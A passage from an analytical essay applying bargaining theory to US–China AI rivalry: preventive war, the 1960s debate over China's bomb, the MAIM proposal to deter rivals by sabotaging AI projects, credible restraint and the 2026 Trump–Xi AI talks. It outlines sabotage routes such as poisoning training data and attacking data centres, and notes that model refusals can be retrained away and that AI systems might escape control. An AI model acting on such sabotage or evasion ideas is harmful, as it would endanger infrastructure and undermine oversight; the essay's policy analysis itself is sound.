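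Nuclear weapons also change how much the speed of a power shift matters. In the base case of Fearon's model, the declining state could win at most 7 by fighting. If the damage it would suffer in a war exceeded that, it would give way rather than attack, however fast power was shifting. A lasting lead might therefore change who gets their way over Taiwan without making preventive war worthwhile. The speed of the shift is most dangerous if a government believes it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent, or believes it can fight over something smaller without risking nuclear war.

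## Preventive attack and sabotage

A government that expected a rival's AI to overturn the balance of power, and trusted none of the rival's promises, would have to decide whether to attack first. The United States faced a similar decision in the early 1960s, when it saw that China was building an atomic bomb.

### China's bomb, 1963–1964

In January 1963, President John F. Kennedy told his advisers that China was becoming America's main antagonist for the late 1960s and beyond. He hoped that a treaty against nuclear tests would hold China back, but China had no intention of signing one. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, uses declassified documents to reconstruct what Kennedy's officials considered next.

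That April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that ranged from diplomacy and propaganda to sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, bombing the nuclear plants, and a nuclear strike on a selected target. In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev brushed the subject aside. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, brought a plan for commando raids to Washington. Kennedy asked whether China wouldn't simply shoot down planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland.

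Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the question again in April 1964, after Kennedy's death. He compared an open American air strike, an air strike by Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and a parachute raid by a team from Taiwan. He doubted that the United States knew where all the important plants were. China could also rebuild, so even a successful attack might only delay its nuclear program. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and much of the world would blame the United States for an unprovoked attack. Above all, he expected a few Chinese bombs to change the balance of power very little, so he thought preventing them didn't justify great political harm or military risk.

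President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed on 15 September that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They kept open the possibility of bombing China's nuclear plants if the United States and China were already fighting for some other reason. They also sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, without success. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

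The test showed how incomplete American intelligence was. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, partly because they had mistaken a fuel factory at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that analysts thought was unfinished. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the bomb's uranium untouched.

China therefore got its first bomb without a deal or a war. But its power relative to the United States changed much less than its technology did. The United States had almost 30,000 nuclear weapons, and China did not deploy a missile that could reach the American mainland until about 1981. In Fearon's model, a small enough shift doesn't lead to war, however sudden it is, so we can't infer from this case what would happen if a rival expected a large, fast shift.

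The US decision not to attack China's nuclear program illustrates the importance of beliefs. Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would transform world politics, but the officials who later studied the question expected little change. They also had more than a year to study it. The risks of an attack were high enough to discourage them even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking the AI industry of the United States or China today would be far more dangerous.

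### A standoff enforced by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that sabotage could restrain AI rivals without a war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the AI data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

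They claim that a country's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. The country could dominate everyone else if it controlled the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. They also argue that such a project is fairly easy to disrupt and very hard to protect. A government that knows its rivals can and will disable its project has little reason to attempt it.

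A rival would probably begin with espionage, for example by hacking the phones or messages of an AI company's staff. It could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Large training runs go wrong often enough that the company might not realise it was under attack. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

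Missiles can reach data centres. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Those attacks took place during a war and hit countries without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of whether China or the United States would risk a similar attack on the other.

The proposal depends on rivals having enough warning to act. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to notice a project early because it would need huge data centres. Building these underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, which would give rivals several more years to interfere. But Hendrycks and colleagues also think that AI research run entirely by AI could fit ten years of progress into one. Rivals might therefore have years of warning before such research began but very little afterwards.

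Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff needs only a shared understanding that it exists, not a treaty. The standoff would then give governments a reason to negotiate. A country that wanted to protect its ordinary data centres could let rivals inspect them, perhaps using AI inspectors that reported only whether a site was following the rules. Governments could build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and eventually share an off-switch. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the agreement not to fortify data centres to the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable.

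In Fearon's model, a declining state can only accept the shift or go to war. Sabotage gives it a third option, and a rising state that fears sabotage has a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on its promises. The threat works only while the rising state's data centres are vulnerable. If its AI became good enough to defend them, the declining state would lose the threat when it most needed it.

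### How likely is an attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should also expect a serious risk of war. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Those governments would therefore see a rival's project as a threat to their survival.

Katzke and Futerman consider how a country might race without provoking an attack. It couldn't rely on its rivals' ignorance, because the case for racing assumes that they realise what is at stake, and the project would be too large to hide. Rivals might hold back if they believed they could win the race themselves, but then the country couldn't be confident of winning either. A rival that attacked would risk nuclear retaliation, though it might hope to keep the conflict limited by using cyberattacks or conventional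 weapons.

Their argument requires both a very fast leap in capability and enough warning for rivals to act before it. Without the leap, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Both can happen if rivals are warned by seeing data centres being built and the leap comes later. But a new data centre could be meant for ordinary customers, so the earliest warning would also be the least reliable.

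Delaney reaches a similar conclusion in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* by applying Fearon's two main explanations for war. One is private information. Rivals will find it harder to judge each other's AI as companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, though spies inside the leading project would reduce the uncertainty.

Delaney is more worried about the commitment problem. He thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A rival might be happy to let another country have superintelligence if it could be sure of sharing the benefits, but without that assurance it might prefer to fight.

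Two readers disagreed in comments on the essay. One put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because disarming a nuclear state is so difficult. The other expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses growing slowly and less visibly. Rivals might then respond as they did to the spread of computers, which alarmed them much less than nuclear weapons did. That would make preventive war unlikely even if relative power were shifting quickly.

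RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash are more sceptical about war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they applied the conditions that make preventive war attractive to AGI and found that the risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe AGI would transform the balance of power. Jack Clark pointed out in his newsletter Import AI that teaching officials about powerful AI could therefore make them more willing to attack. Burdette and three RAND colleagues summed up their view in the title of a July 2025 essay, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

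Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see good reasons both for and against expecting a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have never dealt with anything like it. An attack might fail to stop the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country for doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

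Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. But leaders who had dismissed the possibility for years might have only weeks or months to decide. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race could push a crisis there into war.

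Nobody has good evidence for the probability of a preventive attack over AI. Most of the disagreement is about whether leaders would expect a large and lasting loss of power and think they could prevent it at a tolerable risk. If leaders continue to doubt that superintelligence is possible, those who consider an attack unlikely are probably right. Evidence of runaway AI progress could change leaders' minds quickly, but nuclear weapons would still make open war a desperate choice. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, because a government may think it can avoid retaliation.

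### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In a separate essay on MAIM, Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. The essay assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China threatens sabotage, though the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose its government or its status as a great power if only the United States had superintelligence | 70% |
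| If so, Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If China did this, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three figures gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as a restraint. They also imply about a 17% chance that China would carry out damaging attacks and the United States would refuse to back down. These figures are guesses by one researcher, who takes the proposal seriously but expects it to fail more often than it succeeds, sometimes very dangerously.

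A common objection is that AI has no clear equivalent of a nuclear launch. AI research becomes more automated gradually, so a government could keep expanding its training runs without taking any single step large enough to justify an attack. Delaney replies that an unclear threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, and the uncertainty makes it more cautious. China could also start with minor sabotage to show that it was becoming worried, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

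That reply depends on the United States recognising the sabotage as a warning. American engineers might blame well-hidden sabotage on faulty chips and miss the warning, while obvious sabotage would put the American government under pressure to retaliate. Delaney also notes that AI data centres are closely connected to the economy and the military, so an attack meant only to slow AI research could look like the start of a wider war.

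Retaliation in kind is also a weak deterrent against a country that is behind. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compare this to chess, where a losing player may be glad to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. If China destroyed a leading American project and the United States destroyed a weaker Chinese one in return, China might consider it a good trade. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, neither side can expect to come out ahead.

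Sabotage might not work well enough either, because the leader could spread training across many sites or gradually move it underground. Delaney answers that the most powerful chips are still concentrated in a few places, and protecting them would take long enough for China to catch up. China could even claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, and the American military might hesitate to rely on the model even if the claim were false.

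Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, but the threat of sabotage depends on rival governments being able to spy on those companies and interfere with their work. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Companies might be able to keep out criminals without keeping out the best state hackers, but others may discover the same weaknesses that a government can exploit.

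### Can sabotage buy time for talks?

A six-month delay would give diplomats more time to negotiate, but it wouldn't remove the commitment problem if the shift in power were just as large when it came. To do that, sabotage would also have to make the shift more gradual. In the base case of Fearon's model of preventive war, a shift that would otherwise happen in one year has to take at least eight. If each attack delayed the project by six months, the rival would need 14 successful attacks over the seven extra years. The leader would almost certainly retaliate or improve its defences long before then.

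Sabotage could also help by making a sudden jump less likely. In the same example, the rising state can keep the peace if the chance of the jump in the next period is no more than about 14%. So sabotage that cost nothing and stopped the jump at least 86% of the time would remove the need for war. At that level of risk, though, the rising state would still have to let its rival have almost the whole stake until the danger passed.

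The threat of sabotage might do more good than sabotage itself. Suppose the leader knows that gaining more than about 5.6 percentage points of power in a year would provoke an attack, so it limits itself to five. In Fearon's model, it would then be moving slowly enough to compensate its rival with concessions, and the threat would limit the pace of the shift much as a treaty might, although critics of MAIM would call this a way around the threat. But both governments would need to know how much power each advance in AI added, which nobody can measure. The leader would also have to make the concessions, and a patient rival might still attack to avoid the losses that would add up over many years.

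A leading country that decided to go ahead despite the threat of sabotage would have a reason to hurry. If a rival had a 5% chance of stopping the project each month, a two-year project would have about a 29% chance of finishing, while a one-year project would have about a 54% chance. The threat of sabotage can therefore discourage a country from starting a project but encourage it to rush one it has already started.

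The rival would also have less time. In the earlier hypothetical example, a government needed eight months to detect and respond to a violation. If AI research ran at ten times its normal pace, as Hendrycks and colleagues think it could, eight months would bring almost seven years' worth of progress. The rival would have to respond much faster or attack before the acceleration began.

An earlier attack would have to rely on weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun an intelligence explosion. Early intelligence reports would detect a real one 90% of the time, but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. An alarm would then be correct only about one time in three. If three more months of spying reduced the false alarm rate to 1%, an alarm would be correct about 83% of the time. A government that thought three months would be too late couldn't wait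 for the better evidence, and could easily start one of the mistaken wars that Debs and Monteiro describe.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar effect in exercises at RAND, where participants discussed how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop it would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. People may behave differently when the stakes are real, but American officials considering an attack on China's nuclear programme had far longer to change their minds.

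For these reasons, the threat of sabotage is most likely to help if governments use it early, while AI is still improving gradually, to persuade each other to accept inspections. Without inspections, the threat gives the leader a reason to hide its work and its rival a reason to act on suspicion. Relying on it after AI progress starts to accelerate would be much more dangerous, because both sides would have to act quickly with very little information.

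### Ways to avert an attack

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that a government with a motive for preventive attack will attack only if it also decides that attacking is better than its alternatives. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks outsiders will struggle to predict or monitor progress towards it. His point about beliefs also applies to pace, since leaders will act on the pace they expect. He groups the ways to prevent an attack into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance or rewards.

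A country can protect its AI industry by hiding or strengthening important sites, or by keeping enough spare capacity to recover from an attack. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Protection also deters less when an attacker risks little. A government might well risk a few hackers on a 10% chance of success, even though a general may not risk an army on those odds. Mueller counts striking the rival's weapons first among these protective measures, though doing so could start the war it was meant to prevent.

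Threats of retaliation may cost less than protection, but they work only if a rival believes them. A nuclear threat is credible against a massive missile attack but much less so against a hacker who ruins a training run. A precise red line makes a threat clearer, but it also shows the rival how far it can go without triggering retaliation. Neither threats nor red lines help much if the attacker expects to remain anonymous, so Mueller sees the ability to identify attackers as clearly worth having.

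Reassurance works by making a peaceful future more attractive. The United States and China could share some technology, disclose more about their projects, or leave their data centres vulnerable to sabotage, as MAIM would require. Mueller warns that each will judge the other more by its actions than its words, and that reputations change slowly. A country racing to develop AGI would struggle to convince its rival that it had no plans for domination. Benefits work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

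These approaches can conflict. A country can't make its data centres as secure as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. If it shares technology to reduce suspicion, it may help the rival attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that do little harm to the other approaches, such as building spare capacity, getting better at tracing cyberattacks, and talking with China about risks that worry both countries. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its military, which is hard when AI companies attract investors by predicting enormous change.

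Other writers have proposed similar alternatives to MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint by both sides, mutual assurance and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses more on resilience. It recommends that the United States prepare to withstand AGI's arrival whatever path it takes, without relying on winning the race or slowing it down.

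Resilience to AI-driven attacks wouldn't change the pace of AI progress, but it could make the resulting shift in power smaller. If a country could keep its military communications working during an AI-driven cyberattack, for example, better AI would do less to improve a rival's odds of winning a war. The country would then have less reason to attack early and more time to find out how much of an advantage the rival's lead provided. Resilience takes years to build, however, so it offers little protection to a government that starts only after it sees a rival pulling ahead.

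## Restraint by the leader, slowdowns and the talks of 2026

A country that has made itself hard to attack still has to guess what a stronger rival would do with its lead. The leading state could try to settle the question by promising never to use better AI to dominate others, but it would have to keep that promise when nobody could punish it for breaking it.

### Making a promise believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asked how the United States could make such a promise credible. They think it is far from clear that AI can give any country a decisive strategic advantage, but a rival that feared such an advantage might still start a war. The United States would promise only not to threaten the survival of rival states, and it could still outgrow and out-innovate them. In reply to Americans who would call this a concession to adversaries, Patell and Guest argue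 that the United States would make the promise for its own benefit, because even a war it won against a near-equal would be extremely damaging.

One way to make the promise believable is to send a costly signal, which a bluffer would be less willing to send. The bluffer here is a government that intends to dominate its rivals and only wants to avoid an attack until it can. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost.

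| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The yearly expense of continuing that work |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party |

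Their appendix works through tying hands formally. A leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage. Its rival can't tell whether the leader's government is restrained, and would gain nothing from domination, or aggressive, and would gain $V_D$. The leader first accepts a penalty $m$ that it will suffer if it breaks its promise. The rival then either attacks, which costs each side $c$, or waits. If it waits and the leader dominates it, it loses $V_B$, which is more than $c$. An aggressive leader gets $V_D - m$ by breaking the promise and nothing by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if

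$$m \ge V_D.$$

Suppose war would harm each side by 10, and domination would benefit an aggressive government by 50 and harm its rival by 40. A penalty of 50 would then be enough to make both kinds of government keep their word. Both would accept it to avoid an attack, so the rival would never need to find out which kind it faces.

In this example, the leader can't prove its restraint by spending money unconditionally. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50 later. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing the leader pay, whether all at once or in instalments.

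The size of the power shift makes it hard to find a sufficient penalty for breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how they treat it. A deposit avoids both difficulties, but if AI made the American economy many times larger, even a sum that looks enormous today could be too small to matter.

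Changing leaders are the other difficulty. If the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government, the rival has to consider the chance $p$ that a restrained government will have become aggressive by the time it has the advantage. Waiting costs the rival $pV_B$ on average and attacking costs it $c$, so it waits only if

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

In the example, the limit is 25%. Suppose each new administration had a 10% chance of turning aggressive for good. The risk would be 19% after two changes of government and 27% after three, so the rival would accept a promise that had to last through two changes but not three. A slow approach to a decisive advantage therefore makes this kind of promise harder to trust, unless the rival can wait to see who takes office and still act in time.

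### Taking the option away

The leader could also try to make itself unable to dominate its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or systems that have them but refuse to use them even when the government asks. A rival that believed the guarantee wouldn't have to worry about who governed the United States.

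But no developer can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply retrain it to comply, as a later president could order. The rival would also need to know that the United States was not hiding other advanced systems, which requires much of the verification that AI agreements still lack. A larger power shift weakens the guarantee, because more capable AI offers more ways around it. The AI might help with ordinary research that led to a new weapon, or help build a successor without the guarantee. Developers could try to make each system refuse to build an unrestricted successor, but that would mean suppressing their own ability to change an AI system's goals, which they may need if the system turns out to be dangerous.

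Patell and Guest suggest several weaker steps that the United States could take soon. AI companies could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might do neither. Congress could also close the exceptions that let a president keep a covert operation from most of its members. Ending some of the secrecy around AI-derived weapons might reassure a rival, but the rival might instead learn that such weapons were coming.

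Their more speculative ideas would bind the United States more tightly. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could then destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, and to avoid losing them, the United States would have to attack both its rival and the host at once. This resembles the transfers in Chadefaux's model, because the leader gives up part of the source of its power. Missiles could also be built to stop working over a rival's territory, or important American systems could shut down automatically after a first strike, though an enemy might try to fake a strike to trigger the shutdown. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today.

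### Why doubt makes it easier

All these measures look weakest when the rival is sure that an aggressive state will gain a decisive advantage over it. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be much less sure. A government may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. A promise then only has to bring the combined risk below the point at which the rival would attack.

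With the numbers used above, that point is 25%. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States would gain it at 80%, and the chance that the United States would then use it at 80%. Multiplied together, these give 32%, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 60%, the total would fall to 24% and the rival would wait. A rival that was certain of the first two would wait only if the last figure fell to 25%. If the rival stood to lose 30 instead of 10 by fighting, it would tolerate a risk of up to 75%, so nuclear weapons may do more to prevent an attack than any promise.

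A rival might also expect the advantage to be temporary. The promise would then have to last only until the rival caught up, perhaps a year or two if it had enough chips. This is the most encouraging case for restraint, because a promise that has to last through one election is much easier to believe than a permanent one.

This doubt may not last, however, because every success in AI makes a decisive advantage seem more plausible. A rival that grows more worried may not say so. Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy as a way to find out whether their measures are working, even though private assurances are easy to give and prove little.

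### Mazarr's alternative

Michael Mazarr of RAND expects the shift to be gradual. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that superintelligence will emerge from a thousand small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for even very intelligent AI to master in a simple, predictable way. Like Mueller, he expects that countries will need years to turn better AI into real advantages. If so, no single step would bring a decisive advantage. He worries more about separate dangers, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control.

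Mazarr calls his plan Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would avoid using new capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others. It would also improve its intelligence on AI progress abroad and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. The most important part is resilience, from dispersed data centres to a population trained to cope with disruption. Mazarr compares this resilience to the secure nuclear forces that deterred a first strike in the Cold War.

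Patell and Guest ask the leader not to exploit its advantage, while Mazarr also asks the follower not to attack before the leader gains that advantage. The follower's promise is believable while it has little to fear, but it would be hard to keep if the follower came to expect that it would lose its independence. Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

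His plan therefore assumes the slow power shift that would make preventive war unlikely anyway. He offers evidence that both governments currently share this assumption. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If progress suddenly accelerated, the promises would be the first part of the plan to become harder to keep, and the plan would then depend on how much resilience the two countries had already built.

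### Slowing down, and who slows down

Governments could instead try to make the shift in power slower or smaller. Slower AI progress does this only if it changes the gap between the two countries, which depends on who slows down and when. Suppose one country is eight months ahead and AI capability doubles every four months in both, so the leader's systems are four times as capable. The table shows the effect of different policies after two years.

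| Policy | Result after two years |
|---|---|
| No change | Leader 4 times as capable |
| Both halve their pace on the same date | Leader 4 times as capable |
| Both halve their pace on reaching the same level | Leader 2 times as capable |
| Both stop at the leader's starting level | Equal |
| Only the leader halves its pace | Follower 2 times as capable |
| Export controls halve the follower's pace | Leader 32 times as capable |

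A joint slowdown can leave the balance of power unchanged, depending on its terms. The leader would prefer both countries to slow down on the same date, which preserves its lead. The follower would prefer a limit on capability, because it could keep advancing until it reached the limit. The naval powers had much the same argument over fleet ratios at the Washington Naval Conference.

If only the leader slows down, its lead shrinks. In the example, it could stop for eight months, or continue at half speed for sixteen, before the follower caught up. A short slowdown might reassure the follower. A longer one would put the follower ahead, and the former leader would have to worry about how its rival would use the advantage. The follower would take longer to catch up if it had been relying on the leader's work. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*,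 the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. To the extent that the accusation is true, an American slowdown would slow China too.

Export controls work in the opposite direction because they are meant to preserve or widen the gap. Their supporters can argue that a longer lead would let the United States slow down safely, but China couldn't count on it to do so. Until the United States did slow down, the controls would increase the power shift that China had reason to fear. Another danger, following Monteiro and Debs's argument, is that a weaker state may fight because a stronger one is holding back its growth. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would reduce the American advantage later.

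Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating worldwide. Evaluators alone would not slow anyone down, though they could make later limits easier to check. Coordination among American companies would slow only the United States, so it would use up the American lead unless China joined. Only worldwide cooperation could slow both countries together. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was the use of evaluators, which does not change the balance between the countries.

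In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari went further and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress can't bind China, so such a law would be a unilateral slowdown until China adopted one too.

The Trump administration has rejected anything close to that. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, which his administration calls superintelligence, or SI. But he is open to lighter rules. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi Jinping both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they cost trillions of dollars. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official who took that literally would have more reason to fear an American lead.

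Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, argued against slowing down on the grounds that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best protection was for American companies to stay at the frontier. This is a serious objection to a unilateral slowdown, because defenders need good AI too. It is weaker against a joint slowdown, which would also hold back the attackers' most advanced tools, although it wouldn't remove the models that anyone can already download.

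### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The talks began with a narrow aim. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This would limit what terrorists or criminals could do, but not what either government could do. The summit's new trade board dealt with non-sensitive goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* treats this as a sign that the hardest questions, including advanced chips, AI and export controls, were left out.

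Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the first specific steps. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side, and the two are almost identical except that the American one refers to SI and the Chinese one to AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

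If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation through an incident channel might stop China from treating it as an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. A government can also use the channel to lie, and a rival that already suspects sabotage may not believe an honest explanation.

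In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better testing could prevent accidents in both countries without shifting power between them, so they have little reason to bargain hard over it. For the same reason, it would do nothing about a power shift already under way.

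Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the new limits covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the chips. China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to develop their own chips, and guessed that these companies were many years behind.

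Of these steps, only the chip rule directly limits capability. It applies only to China, which didn't agree to it. It may also affect relative power the most, because the American lead is greatest in computing power.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This second rule is narrower than the first because it would let AI carry out a minor strike on its own.

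The understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the Shenzhen meeting includes it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation in advance. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

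| Step | What it limits | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and shared testing practice | Misunderstanding | What officials share, but not whether companies follow it |
| Incident channel | Misunderstanding | The warnings it receives, but not those that nobody sends |
| American chip rule | Chinese capability | Nothing to check, because the United States imposes it alone |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Conduct | Almost nothing |

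The last of these would be very hard to verify even with a detailed treaty. A drone looks the same whether a soldier or software approves its target, and a government could fake the records. An army could also switch from human to automatic control in seconds, so the breakout time is close to zero. It would be most tempted to switch in wartime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's advice unless the limits are clear.

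The understanding could still do some good, because a few seconds of human judgement might stop a false alarm from becoming a war. Each government has its own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a war, so both would mostly follow the rule anyway and it needs little verification. But the rule doesn't slow AI progress or reduce the advantage that better AI could bring. Bessent described the AI race and the rule on military decisions as two very different matters. In bargaining theory they are connected, because the outcome of the race determines how much power either government would have to break the rule.

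### The view from China

Chinese officials have welcomed the talks in general terms. After the May summit, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the two countries should work together to promote the development and governance of AI. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither man called for a slowdown in these statements. That fits China's position as the follower, since a slowdown that both countries began on the same date would preserve the American lead.

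China has also been careful about language. After the September summit, Trump claimed that Xi liked the name "super intelligence". The foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and Chinese statements continued to use the term "AI".

Sun Chenghao, who studies security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the news agency AFP that the two sides could compare their experience of AI's effects on society, such as on jobs for young people. He suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere. His advice makes sense if the aim is to keep the dialogue going, and cooperation on accidents or terrorism doesn't have to wait for a deal on chips. But separating the chip talks would also remove the most valuable offer from the dialogue. The United States could offer to ease its chip controls in return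 for Chinese limits and inspections, whereas advice about testing gives China little reason to accept either.

An article from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and says the May meeting made the discussion more pragmatic. Other Chinese experts are less hopeful about relations as a whole. According to Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, many Chinese foreign policy specialists expect American hostility to return once Trump leaves office, if not before, and see his personal wish for better relations as the main reason for the present calm.

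That is the problem of changing leaders that Patell and Guest describe, and Chinese experts already expect it. The essay says China is using Trump's last two years to secure practical gains that a later American government might want to keep. Trade agreements suit that strategy, since American farmers and companies would complain if a new president cancelled them. The AI measures don't yet have such supporters. The next president could easily drop an unwritten understanding about military decisions, and China might not notice. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them a chance to put the understanding in writing.
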